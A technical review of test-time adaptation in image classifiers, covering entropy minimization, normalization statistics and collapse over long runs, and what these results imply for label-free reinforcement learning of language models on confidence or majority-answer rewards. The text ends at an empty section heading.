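# Lessons from vision test-time adaptation for label-free self-improvement of language models

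## How a model can learn from its own predictions without labels

Machine-learning models usually learn from gold labels, the correct answers paired with the training inputs. Test-time adaptation instead updates a trained model on the unlabeled data it receives in use, often by making the model more confident in its existing predictions. Researchers developed the idea for image classifiers, where it helps a great deal with corruptions such as noise and blur, but helps less, and less reliably, with new kinds of image, such as sketches instead of photographs. Many groups now train language models in a similar way, using the model's own confidence or its most frequent answer in place of the gold label. The image results raise the question of what to expect when language models train on their own confidence.

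*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the confidence rewards now used for language models to test-time adaptation of image classifiers, and from there to older work on learning from partly labeled data. *Sharpen Before You Adapt* (2026) places majority-answer rewards in the same lineage. *Timbre* (2026) distinguishes test-time adaptation, which optimizes an objective such as the uncertainty of a prediction, from the newer language-model methods, which sample several responses from the model and build a reward from them.

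### Shifts, corruptions and adaptation

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Formally, the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its correct label y changes. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, classifies shifts by which part of that probability changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that maps them to labels doesn't. For example, a blurred photo of a dog should still be labeled "dog". In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but the correct labels change, for instance because new annotators follow a different convention. Most test-time adaptation work addresses covariate shift. This makes sense, since under a pure concept shift the unlabeled inputs don't show that anything has changed.

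A corruption changes the surface of an input but not its content. Noise and blur do this to images, and typing errors do it to text. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used benchmarks that apply 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to existing test images, so the old labels remain valid and every corrupted image has a clean original. A natural shift is a change in the kind of data, such as a new visual style, language or subject, that was not made by applying a filter. Both can count as covariate shifts, but the formal definition does not cover what matters for adaptation, which is how much of what the model learned still applies.

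Tent, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, needs only a trained classifier and unlabeled test images. The classifier assigns each image in a batch a probability for every class, and Tent computes the entropy of those probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Tent takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy, then moves on to the next batch. The step adjusts only the scales and shifts in the network's normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of its parameters. Some restraint of this kind is necessary. A single prediction has a trivial optimum, with all the probability on whichever class was already ahead, and Wang and colleagues guard against it by optimizing a whole batch of predictions over parameters that they share.

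### The assumption that confident predictions are correct

The entropy formula doesn't use the correct answer, so lowering entropy should improve accuracy only if confident predictions tend to be correct. Wang and colleagues checked this on corrupted images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the loss.

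The assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from some labeled examples and, usually, many more unlabeled ones. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) starts from the fact that, for a model that predicts labels from inputs, unlabeled inputs don't change the ordinary likelihood. They help only if the modeler assumes some connection between where the inputs lie and what their labels are. Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated. Their training objective is the log-likelihood of the labeled examples minus λ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled ones, where λ is a weight the modeler chooses. The entropy term moves the boundary between classes away from regions with many examples, because a boundary there would leave many predictions uncertain.

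Grandvalet and Bengio then tested the method where its assumption holds and where it fails. With two clouds of points, one per class, the entropy term cut average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a model that had every label. Unlabeled points were most informative when the clouds barely overlapped. A later test also used two clouds, but the true class boundary ran through the middle of each, so the gap between them no longer marked a change of class. The method did almost no harm there, because cross-validation, which tries out settings on held-back labeled examples, chose a value close to zero for λ, the weight on the entropy term. Label-free adaptation has no labeled examples, so nothing in the procedure lowers that weight when confidence is a bad guide.

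*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) uses nearly the same method, but trains on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as correct labels. Lee's network took the most probable class for each unlabeled image as its label and recomputed it at every parameter update. On handwritten digits with 600 labeled examples, test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee argued that the procedure is in effect entropy minimization, since training toward a single class drives the predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1. The method also relied on real labels. The pseudo-labels had zero weight early in training and gained weight gradually, and Lee warned that too much weight disturbs learning even on the labeled data.

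Without labels, both techniques can reinforce the model's mistakes. Xiao and Snoek describe this as error accumulation, in which a distribution shift makes some predictions wrong, the model trains on them, and the errors build up as adaptation continues.

### A model with three answers

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Squaring these gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The accuracy of a single sampled answer rises from 0.5 to 0.66 if A is correct, but falls from 0.3 to 0.24 if B is correct. An objective that depends only on entropy has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether accuracy improved.

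*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for moving probability toward outputs the model already prefers, whether or not they are correct.

How often sharpening helps depends on how confidence relates to accuracy. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a model gives the probabilities above on many questions and is calibrated for all three answers, so A is right on 50% of the questions, B on 30% and C on 20%. A single sample is then right 38% of the time on average. Squaring the probabilities raises this to 42%, and further sharpening can raise it to at most 50%, the accuracy of always answering A. A calibrated model therefore gains from sharpening on average, although it becomes less likely to answer correctly on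 the half of these questions where A is wrong. It also loses its calibration, since after squaring it gives 66% to an answer that is right half the time.

In practice, language models can be overconfident or underconfident. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered directly but underconfident when they reasoned step by step on math problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. This is close to an ideal case for sharpening, because the top answer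 is usually correct and still has a lot of probability to gain.

### Sampled responses and rewards

A classifier can list the probability of every class, but a language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and there are too many possible responses to list. Training methods therefore sample several responses to the same prompt and, on tasks such as mathematics, extract a final answer from each.

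Reinforcement learning uses those samples to update the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it does not, and training raises the expected reward. The check is usually a match with the known solution in mathematics, or passing unit tests in programming (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The label-free methods keep this loop but replace the check with an intrinsic reward, which is computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities.

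A common algorithm for the update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the average reward of the sampled group instead. Each response receives an advantage,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation,

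and the update makes the tokens of responses with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits how much any one step can gain from changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes the same formula out for rewards of 0 and 1. Take ten responses from the three-answer model, five with A, three with B and two with C, and let B be correct. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.46, so each B response has an advantage of about +1.53 and every other response about −0.65. If the reward goes to the majority answer instead, the A responses get +1 and the correct B responses get −1. When all ten responses earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

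Reinforcement learning can also produce the squaring in the example. Huang and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log-probability of a response under the original model, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from that model. The best solution makes each response's new probability proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. When β = 1, this means squaring the probabilities and renormalizing. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the single most likely response.

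### Three measures of accuracy

Pass@1, the accuracy on one sample, shows only part of what a model can do. Two other measures use k samples per question. Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer, and pass@k is the chance that at least one sample is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k from n responses, of which c are correct. The estimate is one minus the probability that k responses picked at random from the n, without replacement, are all wrong. Putting the measured pass@1 into 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ instead gives values that are too low on average.

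For the three-answer model the measures come apart as follows, with the value before squaring on the left of each arrow.

| Correct answer | pass@1 | pass@10 | maj@k for large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.66 | above 0.99 in both cases | near 1 in both cases |
| B | 0.30 → 0.24 | 0.97 → 0.93 | near 0 in both cases |
| C | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.89 → 0.67 | near 0 in both cases |

Sharpening brings pass@1 closer to the accuracy a majority vote would already have given, and it can make rarer answers harder to find. Something similar can happen when the reward is correct. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR with true verification. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. *DeepSeekMath* likewise reports that reinforcement learning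 raised maj@k but left pass@k unchanged. A rise in pass@1 alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to solve anything new.

Lucky guesses can also produce a high pass@k. On a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing has a pass@10 of about 0.94. Guessing is less of a problem on open-ended questions. Yue and colleagues read one base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it solved at least once, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them.

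### Two readings of "carries over"

In a literal comparison between language and vision, text with typing errors corresponds to blurred images, and text in a new language or on a new subject corresponds to sketches. If the vision pattern carries over in this sense, label-free training should help most on noisy text and least on unfamiliar languages and subjects.

On the structural reading, the relevant difference is whether the model lacks the ability a task requires or has it but expresses it badly. Corruptions would then be easy for an image classifier because it has already learned what dogs look like and blur only disturbs its processing, whereas a sketch may require features it never learned. Huang and colleagues give the theoretical basis for applying this to language models. Self-training cannot create information the model doesn't already have, so any gain has to come from "hidden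 knowledge" that ordinary sampling fails to bring out. One possible reason it stays hidden, they suggest, is that computing the probability of a given response is easy but finding the most probable response can be intractable, so a model may rank a good answer highly and still seldom produce it.

The readings can lead to opposite predictions. A hard competition problem in clean English involves no corruption and perhaps no shift in subject, yet the model may be unable to solve it. A simple arithmetic question in a less common language is a natural shift, but a model that solves the same question in English may need only a little adaptation.

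The structural reading is also harder to test, because "has the ability" needs a measure that does not depend on whether the training worked. The accuracy measures provide a rough one. If the correct answer never appears in many samples, the model probably lacks the ability. If the correct answer is the most common one but has only a weak plurality, the model has the ability but expresses it badly. The case where B is correct is hard to classify, because the model produces B in nearly every batch of ten samples, and so can solve the problem by pass@k, but is more confident in A. The result of training on confidence depends mainly on which answer ranks first, and checking whether that answer is correct requires a gold label.

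## Image classifiers adapted at test time, on corruptions, natural shifts and long runs

Tent changes an image classifier in two ways at once, and only one of them has to do with confidence. Both changes happen in the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. For each channel (the output of one feature detector), a normalization layer computes

x̄ = (x − μ) / σ, and then x′ = γx̄ + β.

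Here x is the incoming value, μ and σ are a mean and a standard deviation, and γ and β are the scale and shift that the network learned in training. Most of the networks below use batch normalization, where an ordinary classifier uses values of μ and σ stored during training. Tent discards those values, and every normalization layer recomputes μ and σ from each batch of test images as it passes through the network. The entropy step updates γ and β after the predictions are made, so it takes effect only from the next batch.

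Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images, and fog changes these to 14 and 1. With the stored values, an average foggy input comes out at (14 − 10) / 2 = 2, which on clear images would indicate an unusually strong feature. With values recomputed from the foggy images, it comes out at 0, as an average input did in training. This correction uses no predictions. It has no direct counterpart in most language models, whose normalization layers compute their statistics from each input separately and so store none that could go out of date. The entropy step therefore provides the part of Tent's gain that is relevant to language models.

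### Fresh statistics and entropy on corrupted images

On small corrupted images, most of the improvement comes from the fresh statistics. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured an error of 40.8% at the highest level of corruption without adaptation, 17.3% with fresh statistics alone, and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. The entropy step therefore accounted for 3 points of the 26.5-point reduction in error on CIFAR-10 and about 5 of the 30 points on CIFAR-100.

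The entropy step contributes more on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 methods under shared settings, mostly with batches of 64 images, at the highest level of corruption. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified 18.2% of the images correctly without adaptation, 31.7% with fresh statistics and 43.8% with Tent, so the entropy step added 12.1 points to the 13.5 from the statistics. EATA, a later method that skips images with high-entropy predictions and penalizes moving parameters far from their starting values, reached 48.3%. Wang and colleagues had found a smaller difference between Tent and fresh statistics on ImageNet-C, 44.0% error against 49.9%, but they averaged over all five levels of corruption.

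Yu and colleagues also adapted a vision transformer. Because it uses layer normalization, it has no batch statistics to refresh, and any gain had to come from the gradient steps. Tent raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 31.6% to 51.1%, and EATA raised it to 64.8%, so entropy minimization can produce a large improvement by itself. Despite the higher average, Tent lowered the transformer's accuracy on images with simulated frost from 26.6% to 20.0%, and after ten passes over the same images accuracy was 0.5%. Language models are also transformers, so this experiment is a closer precedent for them than the ResNet results.

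### Smaller gains on new visual styles

The same benchmark includes two datasets of natural shifts. Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet126 has 126 classes, shown as clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues trained a network on one style and adapted it to another without labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all twelve pairs of training and test styles.

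| Adaptation | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | Office-Home | DomainNet126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 18.2 | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| Fresh statistics | 79.0 | 31.7 | 59.3 | 59.0 |
| Tent, ten passes | 81.7 | 44.9 | 62.8 | 58.4 |
| EATA, one pass | 81.5 | 48.3 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| T3A, one pass | 61.2 | 18.1 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

EATA removed about 37% of the errors on ImageNet-C, 10% on DomainNet126 and 2% on Office-Home. The networks started from higher accuracy on the last two, which left less to gain, but that doesn't explain why EATA removed a smaller share of their errors. Recomputing the normalization statistics slightly lowered accuracy on Office-Home. Yu and colleagues suggest that a change of style barely changes the means and variances that a normalization layer tracks, so correcting them achieves little.

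T3A has nearly the opposite profile. It leaves the network's features unchanged and uses the test images to adjust each class's prototype, which is roughly the typical feature vector for that class. On both natural shifts, it was the best of the methods that adapt during a single pass, but it did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-C, and it cut accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 37.7%. This may be because corruption damages the features themselves, whereas a new style leaves them usable but moves the region where each class lies. Yu and colleagues give another possible explanation, which is that the networks for the natural shifts had an extra layer that may have produced more informative features, and this would favor T3A.

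Networks could improve on natural shifts without labels. NRC, which makes several passes over the whole test set and encourages the network to give images with similar features the same class, reached 69.6% accuracy on Office-Home, almost ten points above the unadapted network. AdaContrast, which trains the network to give different crops and distortions of one image similar features, reached 69.2% on DomainNet126. On ImageNet-C, NRC reached 32.1% and AdaContrast 27.5%, both far behind Tent.

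### Natural shifts that behave like corruptions

The gains from test-time adaptation do not divide cleanly between corruptions and natural shifts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, found that Tent cut error from 39.5% to 22.7% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. That gain, on a natural shift, is as large as many on corruptions. Most of it came from recomputing the normalization statistics on test data, which alone cut error to 27.6%. On Office-Home, which also spans several styles, Tent only cut error from 39.2% to 37.6%.

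Adaptation raised error on a third natural shift, CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by the same procedure as the original CIFAR-10 test images. Fresh statistics alone raised error from 12.8% to 19.0%, and Tent, which adds the entropy step, raised it to 17.9%. The increase therefore came from the fresh statistics, and the entropy step reduced it slightly. Fresh statistics probably did worse because the stored values still suited such similar photographs and a small batch gives a noisier estimate. Wang and colleagues had also found no improvement from Tent on CIFAR-10.1 or on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs for the ImageNet classes.

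The digit experiments in the original Tent paper are perhaps the most informative, because they test the same shift in both directions. A network trained on house numbers from street photographs misread 18.2% of plain handwritten digits. Recomputing the normalization statistics on the test images lowered this to 15.7%, and one pass of Tent lowered it to 10.0%. A network trained on the handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. The first network could already find digits among colors, clutter and many typefaces, so it had probably learned most of what it needed to read plain ones. The second had seen only plain digits and had not learned to deal with clutter. These results fit the structural reading of the vision pattern, that adaptation helps when a model has an ability but expresses it badly.

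Low starting accuracy does not by itself predict failure. The ResNet-50 started at only 18.2% on ImageNet-C and improved greatly, while the handwritten-digit network started at 28.7% on house numbers and became less accurate. But random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet-C and 10% on digits, so the ResNet-50 had kept much more of its ability than the raw accuracies suggest.

### Results when the true labels choose the settings

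Poor tuning might account for some of these failures. Tent's results depend heavily on the learning rate and the number of gradient steps per batch, and there is no obvious way to choose these without labels. Zhao and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at a learning rate of 0.005, and found that it reached 73.3% accuracy with one step per batch but 33.7% with five.

Zhao and colleagues therefore used the true labels, which a real deployment would not have, to decide when to stop adapting on each batch. For methods that carry their changes from batch to batch, they also searched for the best combination of learning rate and number of steps. Even then, none of the methods they tested handled all the common types of shift. The most damaging case for Tent used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, only reordered so that a few classes dominated at any one time. Error was 7.8%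 without adaptation, 77.8% when the normalization statistics were recomputed on each batch, and 76.3% with Tent. If nearly every image in a batch shows a ship, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what marks them as ships.

A method called MEMO had an error of just 0.1% on that reordered stream. It adapts the model to one image at a time, by making the model's predictions on several altered copies of the image agree, and then restores the original model. But it barely helped on ImageNet-C, where error fell from 82.4% to 81.3%. When Zhao and colleagues let MEMO carry its changes forward from image to image, error there rose to 99.4%.

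Using true labels to stop adaptation at the best moment on each batch improved accuracy on the first several batches, but accuracy on later batches unexpectedly dropped quickly. The parameters that do best on the current batch can be a bad starting point for the next, so even a perfect check of current accuracy does not make continued adaptation safe.

The quality of the original model also affected the results. Zhao and colleagues saved a network at many points during training and adapted each version to corrupted images. Versions that did better on these images before adaptation also did better after it, and one entropy-based method, SHOT, made some of the weakest versions worse.

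### The same comparison on CLIP

Most of these experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of classes. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 methods on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. The version tested was a vision transformer. The natural shifts were newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that are hard for standard classifiers.

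Methods that adjust the normalization layers again did best on corruptions. DeYO, which refines Tent by choosing more carefully which images to learn from, raised average accuracy from 25.5% to 35.0% on corrupted images, but only from 57.2% to 57.9% on natural shifts. Plain Tent gained 1.4 points on corruptions and 0.4 on natural shifts. The earlier pattern of larger gains on corruptions than on natural shifts therefore also holds for a different model, at least for methods of this family.

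This pattern does not hold for entropy minimization in general. TPS, another method in the study, also minimizes entropy, but it leaves CLIP's layers unchanged and learns a small correction to the vector that represents each class description. TPS gained 5.8 points on natural shifts and 1.9 on corruptions, the reverse of Tent's ordering. A normalization layer is well suited to undoing a change in brightness or contrast, while a correction to the class vectors seems better suited to recognizing a line drawing of a sofa. If this is right, part of the vision pattern reflects the parameters that Tent updates, and the pattern gives little reason to expect the same ordering in a language model that updates all its weights or a different subset.

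TPS also uses more evidence about each image, which complicates the comparison. It makes many altered copies of the image, keeps the ones with confident predictions, and minimizes entropy over those. Huang and colleagues found that using more copies added 7.5 points for TPS, and that removing the confidence filter lowered its score by about 7.8. Some of the benefit may not need training. ZERO, which only takes a vote among the confident copies, reached 60.9% on the natural shifts, while TPT, which uses such copies to train the text prompt by minimizing entropy, reached 59.9%. For language models, the corresponding comparison is between training on the majority answer and only taking the majority vote.

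The study also shows that confidence can be a good measure of accuracy before training and still be a bad thing to keep optimizing. Across batches of images, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93, so CLIP was usually more accurate on the batches where it was more confident. TPT normally restores the original prompt after every image. When Huang and colleagues let the changes to the prompt build up instead, accuracy was good over the first 500 images, fell below 10% within four stretches of that length, and ended near 3%.

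### Adapting without any correctly classified images

The usual explanation of Tent is that confident predictions are mostly correct, so strengthening them mostly strengthens correct answers. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Entropy Enigma* by adapting a network only on images it had initially misclassified. They split ImageNet images with a medium level of Gaussian noise into an adaptation set and a measurement set, then removed from the adaptation set every image that the original network classified correctly, about 45% of the total. They ran Tent for up to 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the full measurement set.

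Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when Tent adapted to all the images. In a stricter version, Press and colleagues removed every image whose true class was among the network's ten most probable classes, and accuracy still rose by 7.9 points. The network's predictions on the images removed in the first version were also more confident than average, with a mean entropy of 1.85 compared with 2.84 for the full set.

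Two features of Tent make this result less surprising. Tent adjusts scales and shifts that all images share, so a step that makes the prediction for one noisy image more confident also changes how the network processes noise in the others. Tent also stores no labels and instead sharpens the network's current predictions. The network misclassified every image in the adaptation set at the start, but as its features improved, some images could move to the right class, and later steps would then strengthen those correct predictions.

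The simple confidence explanation treats each prediction separately and holds that making it more confident helps if the top class is right. This explanation is incomplete, because nearly all the benefit in the experiment remained when every prediction was initially wrong. Much of the benefit must therefore come from how the updates change the shared features. The same puzzle arises for language models that improve while training on wrong majority answers.

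Correct predictions may still matter, since the gain shrank as Press and colleagues removed more images, although some of the decline may reflect a smaller and harder set. The experiment also covers only one kind of noise at one strength. Its result is in some tension with EATA, which discards uncertain images and does better than Tent on ImageNet-C. Perhaps both results hold because uncertain images carry a useful but noisy signal, so a network can learn from them if it has nothing else but does better with confident ones.

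### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Press and colleagues propose a different account, based on the network's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that the network computes for an image just before the final layer chooses a class. Minimizing entropy pulls the embeddings of test images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay near the embeddings of training images from the same classes, and accuracy rises. After many more steps, the clusters drift away from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls.

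They measured this on a ResNet-50 over 50,000 steps of Tent, using three collections of corrupted images and analyzing only 16 classes. One measure, the silhouette score, is high when embeddings are close to others in their own cluster and far from the nearest other cluster. The other, which they call shift distance, is the average distance between each cluster's center and the mean training embedding of its matched class.

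The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and while it was declining. Shift distance hardly changed while accuracy improved, then grew as accuracy declined, and during the decline its correlation with the change in accuracy was −0.79. A plausible reason for this link is that Tent doesn't update the final layer, so the class boundaries stay fixed after training, and a tight cluster that has moved across a boundary produces confident errors.

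This evidence is correlational, and all of it comes from corruptions. Still, it explains how collapse can happen while every visible sign looks good, since predictions keep becoming more confident and clusters tidier. Shift distance would give a warning, but measuring it requires the training images, which are usually unavailable during adaptation. There is also no standard number of steps after which to stop, because the turning point varied with the data. Press and colleagues instead estimated accuracy by counting how many predictions changed during adaptation.

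### Long runs, resets and fixed teachers

If the useful changes come early, one remedy is to reset the network regularly. RDumb, which Press and other colleagues published in 2023, minimizes entropy for 1,000 steps, restores the original network, and repeats. Each reset discards what the network has learned but limits how far it can drift.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested RDumb and other methods on much longer runs, and on natural shifts as well as corruptions. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. For DomainNet-126, they used a network trained on photographs and tested it on clip art, paintings and sketches. They ran each method through the images once and, in a separate experiment, 20 times in a row. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the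 whole run, with batches of 64.

| Adaptation | ImageNet-C, once | 20 times | ImageNet-R, once | 20 times | DomainNet-126, once | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Fresh statistics | 31.4 | 31.4 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 54.5 | 54.4 |
| Tent | 37.3 | 11.1 | 42.6 | 36.4 | 58.0 | 18.4 |
| EATA | 42.0 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| RDumb | 40.0 | 41.7 | 46.2 | 47.5 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
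| CoTTA | 36.8 | 52.8 | 42.8 | 50.5 | 58.9 | 45.6 |

Tent's score on a single pass through ImageNet-C is lower here than the 43.8% Yu and colleagues reported because the network went through all 15 corruptions in sequence without being reset. Yu and colleagues got 37.1% when they did the same.

Over one pass, Tent raised accuracy on both natural shifts, by 6.4 points on ImageNet-R and 3.3 on DomainNet-126. Over 20 passes, the gain on ImageNet-R disappeared and accuracy on DomainNet-126 fell far below that of the unadapted network. With batches of 10, which mean more updates and noisier statistics, Tent averaged 17.4% on ImageNet-R. Accuracy stayed stable throughout when only the statistics were refreshed, so the entropy updates caused the decline.

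Sójka and colleagues also used a stream of 7.5 million corrupted images with no repeats. Tent scored 1.2% on it, compared with 16.8% for the unadapted network and 37.0% for RDumb, so repeated images do not explain Tent's low accuracy either.

Long runs do not always end in decline. EATA improved with repetition on all three datasets in the table, although on CIFAR-10-C it fell from 79.8% to 61.6%. CoTTA improved greatly on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R but lost 13 points on DomainNet-126. The type of shift does not separate the stable runs from the unstable ones. EATA and RDumb both keep some tie to the original network, EATA through a penalty and RDumb through resets.

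CoTTA belongs to a family of methods that was supposed to provide such a tie. They use two copies of the network. A student learns from the test images by matching the predictions of a teacher, and the teacher's parameters follow a slow average of the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student.

(This β is unrelated to the shift in a normalization layer.) A typical value is 0.999. After n steps the original network has a weight of βⁿ in the teacher, which is about 0.37 after 1,000 steps and less than 0.0001 after 10,000. The teacher therefore changes slowly, but it eventually consists almost entirely of past students and passes their mistakes on to the next one. Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging only delays the buildup of errors. Accuracy ended at least one point below the unadapted network's in 21 of 40 cases, which covered four methods of this kind, five long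 benchmarks and two batch sizes.

Their remedy is to set β to 1, so that the teacher's parameters never change. In a simplified test, the student learned only to match the teacher's predictions, while the teacher received an altered version of the image. After one pass through ImageNet-C, accuracy was similar with either teacher, at 27.3% with the moving one and 28.8% with the fixed one. Over 20 passes, accuracy was 7.9% with the moving teacher and 31.3% with the fixed one.

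Fixing the teacher improves stability but can reduce accuracy. It lowered CoTTA's accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C from 52.8% to 35.4%, because the student could no longer move far enough to use what it had been learning. Whether a fixed or a moving teacher is better depends on the length of the run. In another test, a teacher with β = 0.9999 beat the fixed teacher over 20 repetitions but had fallen well below it by the 100th.

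Average accuracy can also stay high after adaptation has begun to damage a network. Sójka and colleagues tracked the proportion of images that the original network classified correctly and the adapted one got wrong. CoTTA had the highest average accuracy of any method on long runs of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but this proportion rose steadily with each repetition, while with the fixed teacher it stayed level.

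## Question-answering models adapted to noisy, translated and out-of-domain text

A direct test of the vision pattern on text needs one language model that adapts to noise, new languages and new subjects by the same methods. Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, built a benchmark for this called COLDQA. They trained two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual language model with well under a billion parameters, on SQuAD, a set of 87,599 English questions about short passages. Every answer is a stretch of the passage, so the model gives each position a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end, rather than writing text. The model is therefore a classifier, and methods for image classifiers apply to it with little change.

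The benchmark covers shifts in noise, language and domain. The noisy questions contain errors from speech recognition, typing and machine translation. In one version a program generated the errors, and in the other people produced them. For language shift, Ye and colleagues used XQuAD, with 11 languages including English, and MLQA, with seven including English. For domain shift, they used five English datasets from other sources, such as news articles and search results.

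### Tent, pseudo-labeling and online imitation learning

The model answers a batch of 8 or 16 questions and then updates all its parameters. On the noise and language sets, it also repeats the update on the last few batches, which it keeps in a small memory. A noise set has 1,190 questions, so one run takes roughly 750 gradient steps.

Tent and pseudo-labeling work as they do on images, except that the classes are positions in the passage. The methods differ in which predictions they update most strongly. If two positions each have probability 0.5, the entropy gradient is zero and Tent changes nothing, whereas pseudo-labeling picks one position and raises its probability. If one of the two already has probability 0.99, Tent's gradient on its score is about 4.5 times as large as pseudo-labeling's.

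Ye and colleagues proposed online imitation learning (OIL), which uses two copies of the model. An expert predicts an answer ŷ, and a learner minimizes −log p(ŷ). On the noisy questions, the learner skips answers with a loss of 0.5 or more, so it trains only on those to which it already assigns a probability above about 0.61. The expert's parameters are a slow moving average of the learner's, as with the moving teachers used on images, usually with a weight of 0.99 on the old values. The expert therefore also drifts from the original model over the 750 updates of a noise run. OIL also corrects for biases the expert retains from SQuAD, and this correction added 0.4 points to the smaller model's average.

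### Gains by type of shift

The table shows exact match (the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer) before adaptation, then the change in percentage points under each method. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Test set | Base, before | Tent | Pseudo-labels | OIL | Large, before | Tent | Pseudo-labels | OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic noise | 66.6 | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | 65.6 | −12.6 | +5.7 | +6.0 |
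| Human-made noise | 66.1 | +1.7 | +2.1 | +2.4 | 64.2 | −9.9 | +5.2 | +5.9 |
| XQuAD (languages) | 55.6 | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.4 | 63.2 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| MLQA (languages) | 47.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.3 | 53.9 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Five domains | 40.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +1.7 | 46.2 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +3.8 |

With pseudo-labeling or OIL, the large model roughly reproduces the vision pattern. It gains five or six points on noise, about one or less on other languages, and an amount in between on domain change. The base model does not follow this pattern, since it gains slightly more on XQuAD than on noise with pseudo-labeling, and its domain average falls a little.

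The large model's gain on new domains is also uneven. Pseudo-labeling added 11.7 points on SearchQA, which pairs questions with text from a search engine, and 6.5 on NaturalQA, which uses questions that people typed into a search engine. These two datasets account for over 90% of the average gain. The other three gained 0.7 points or less, including NewsQA, where the change of subject, from encyclopedia to news, seems most obvious. OIL had nearly the same average gain, but it added 10.1 points on NaturalQA and only 3.0 on SearchQA.

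### Where the noise and language gains come from

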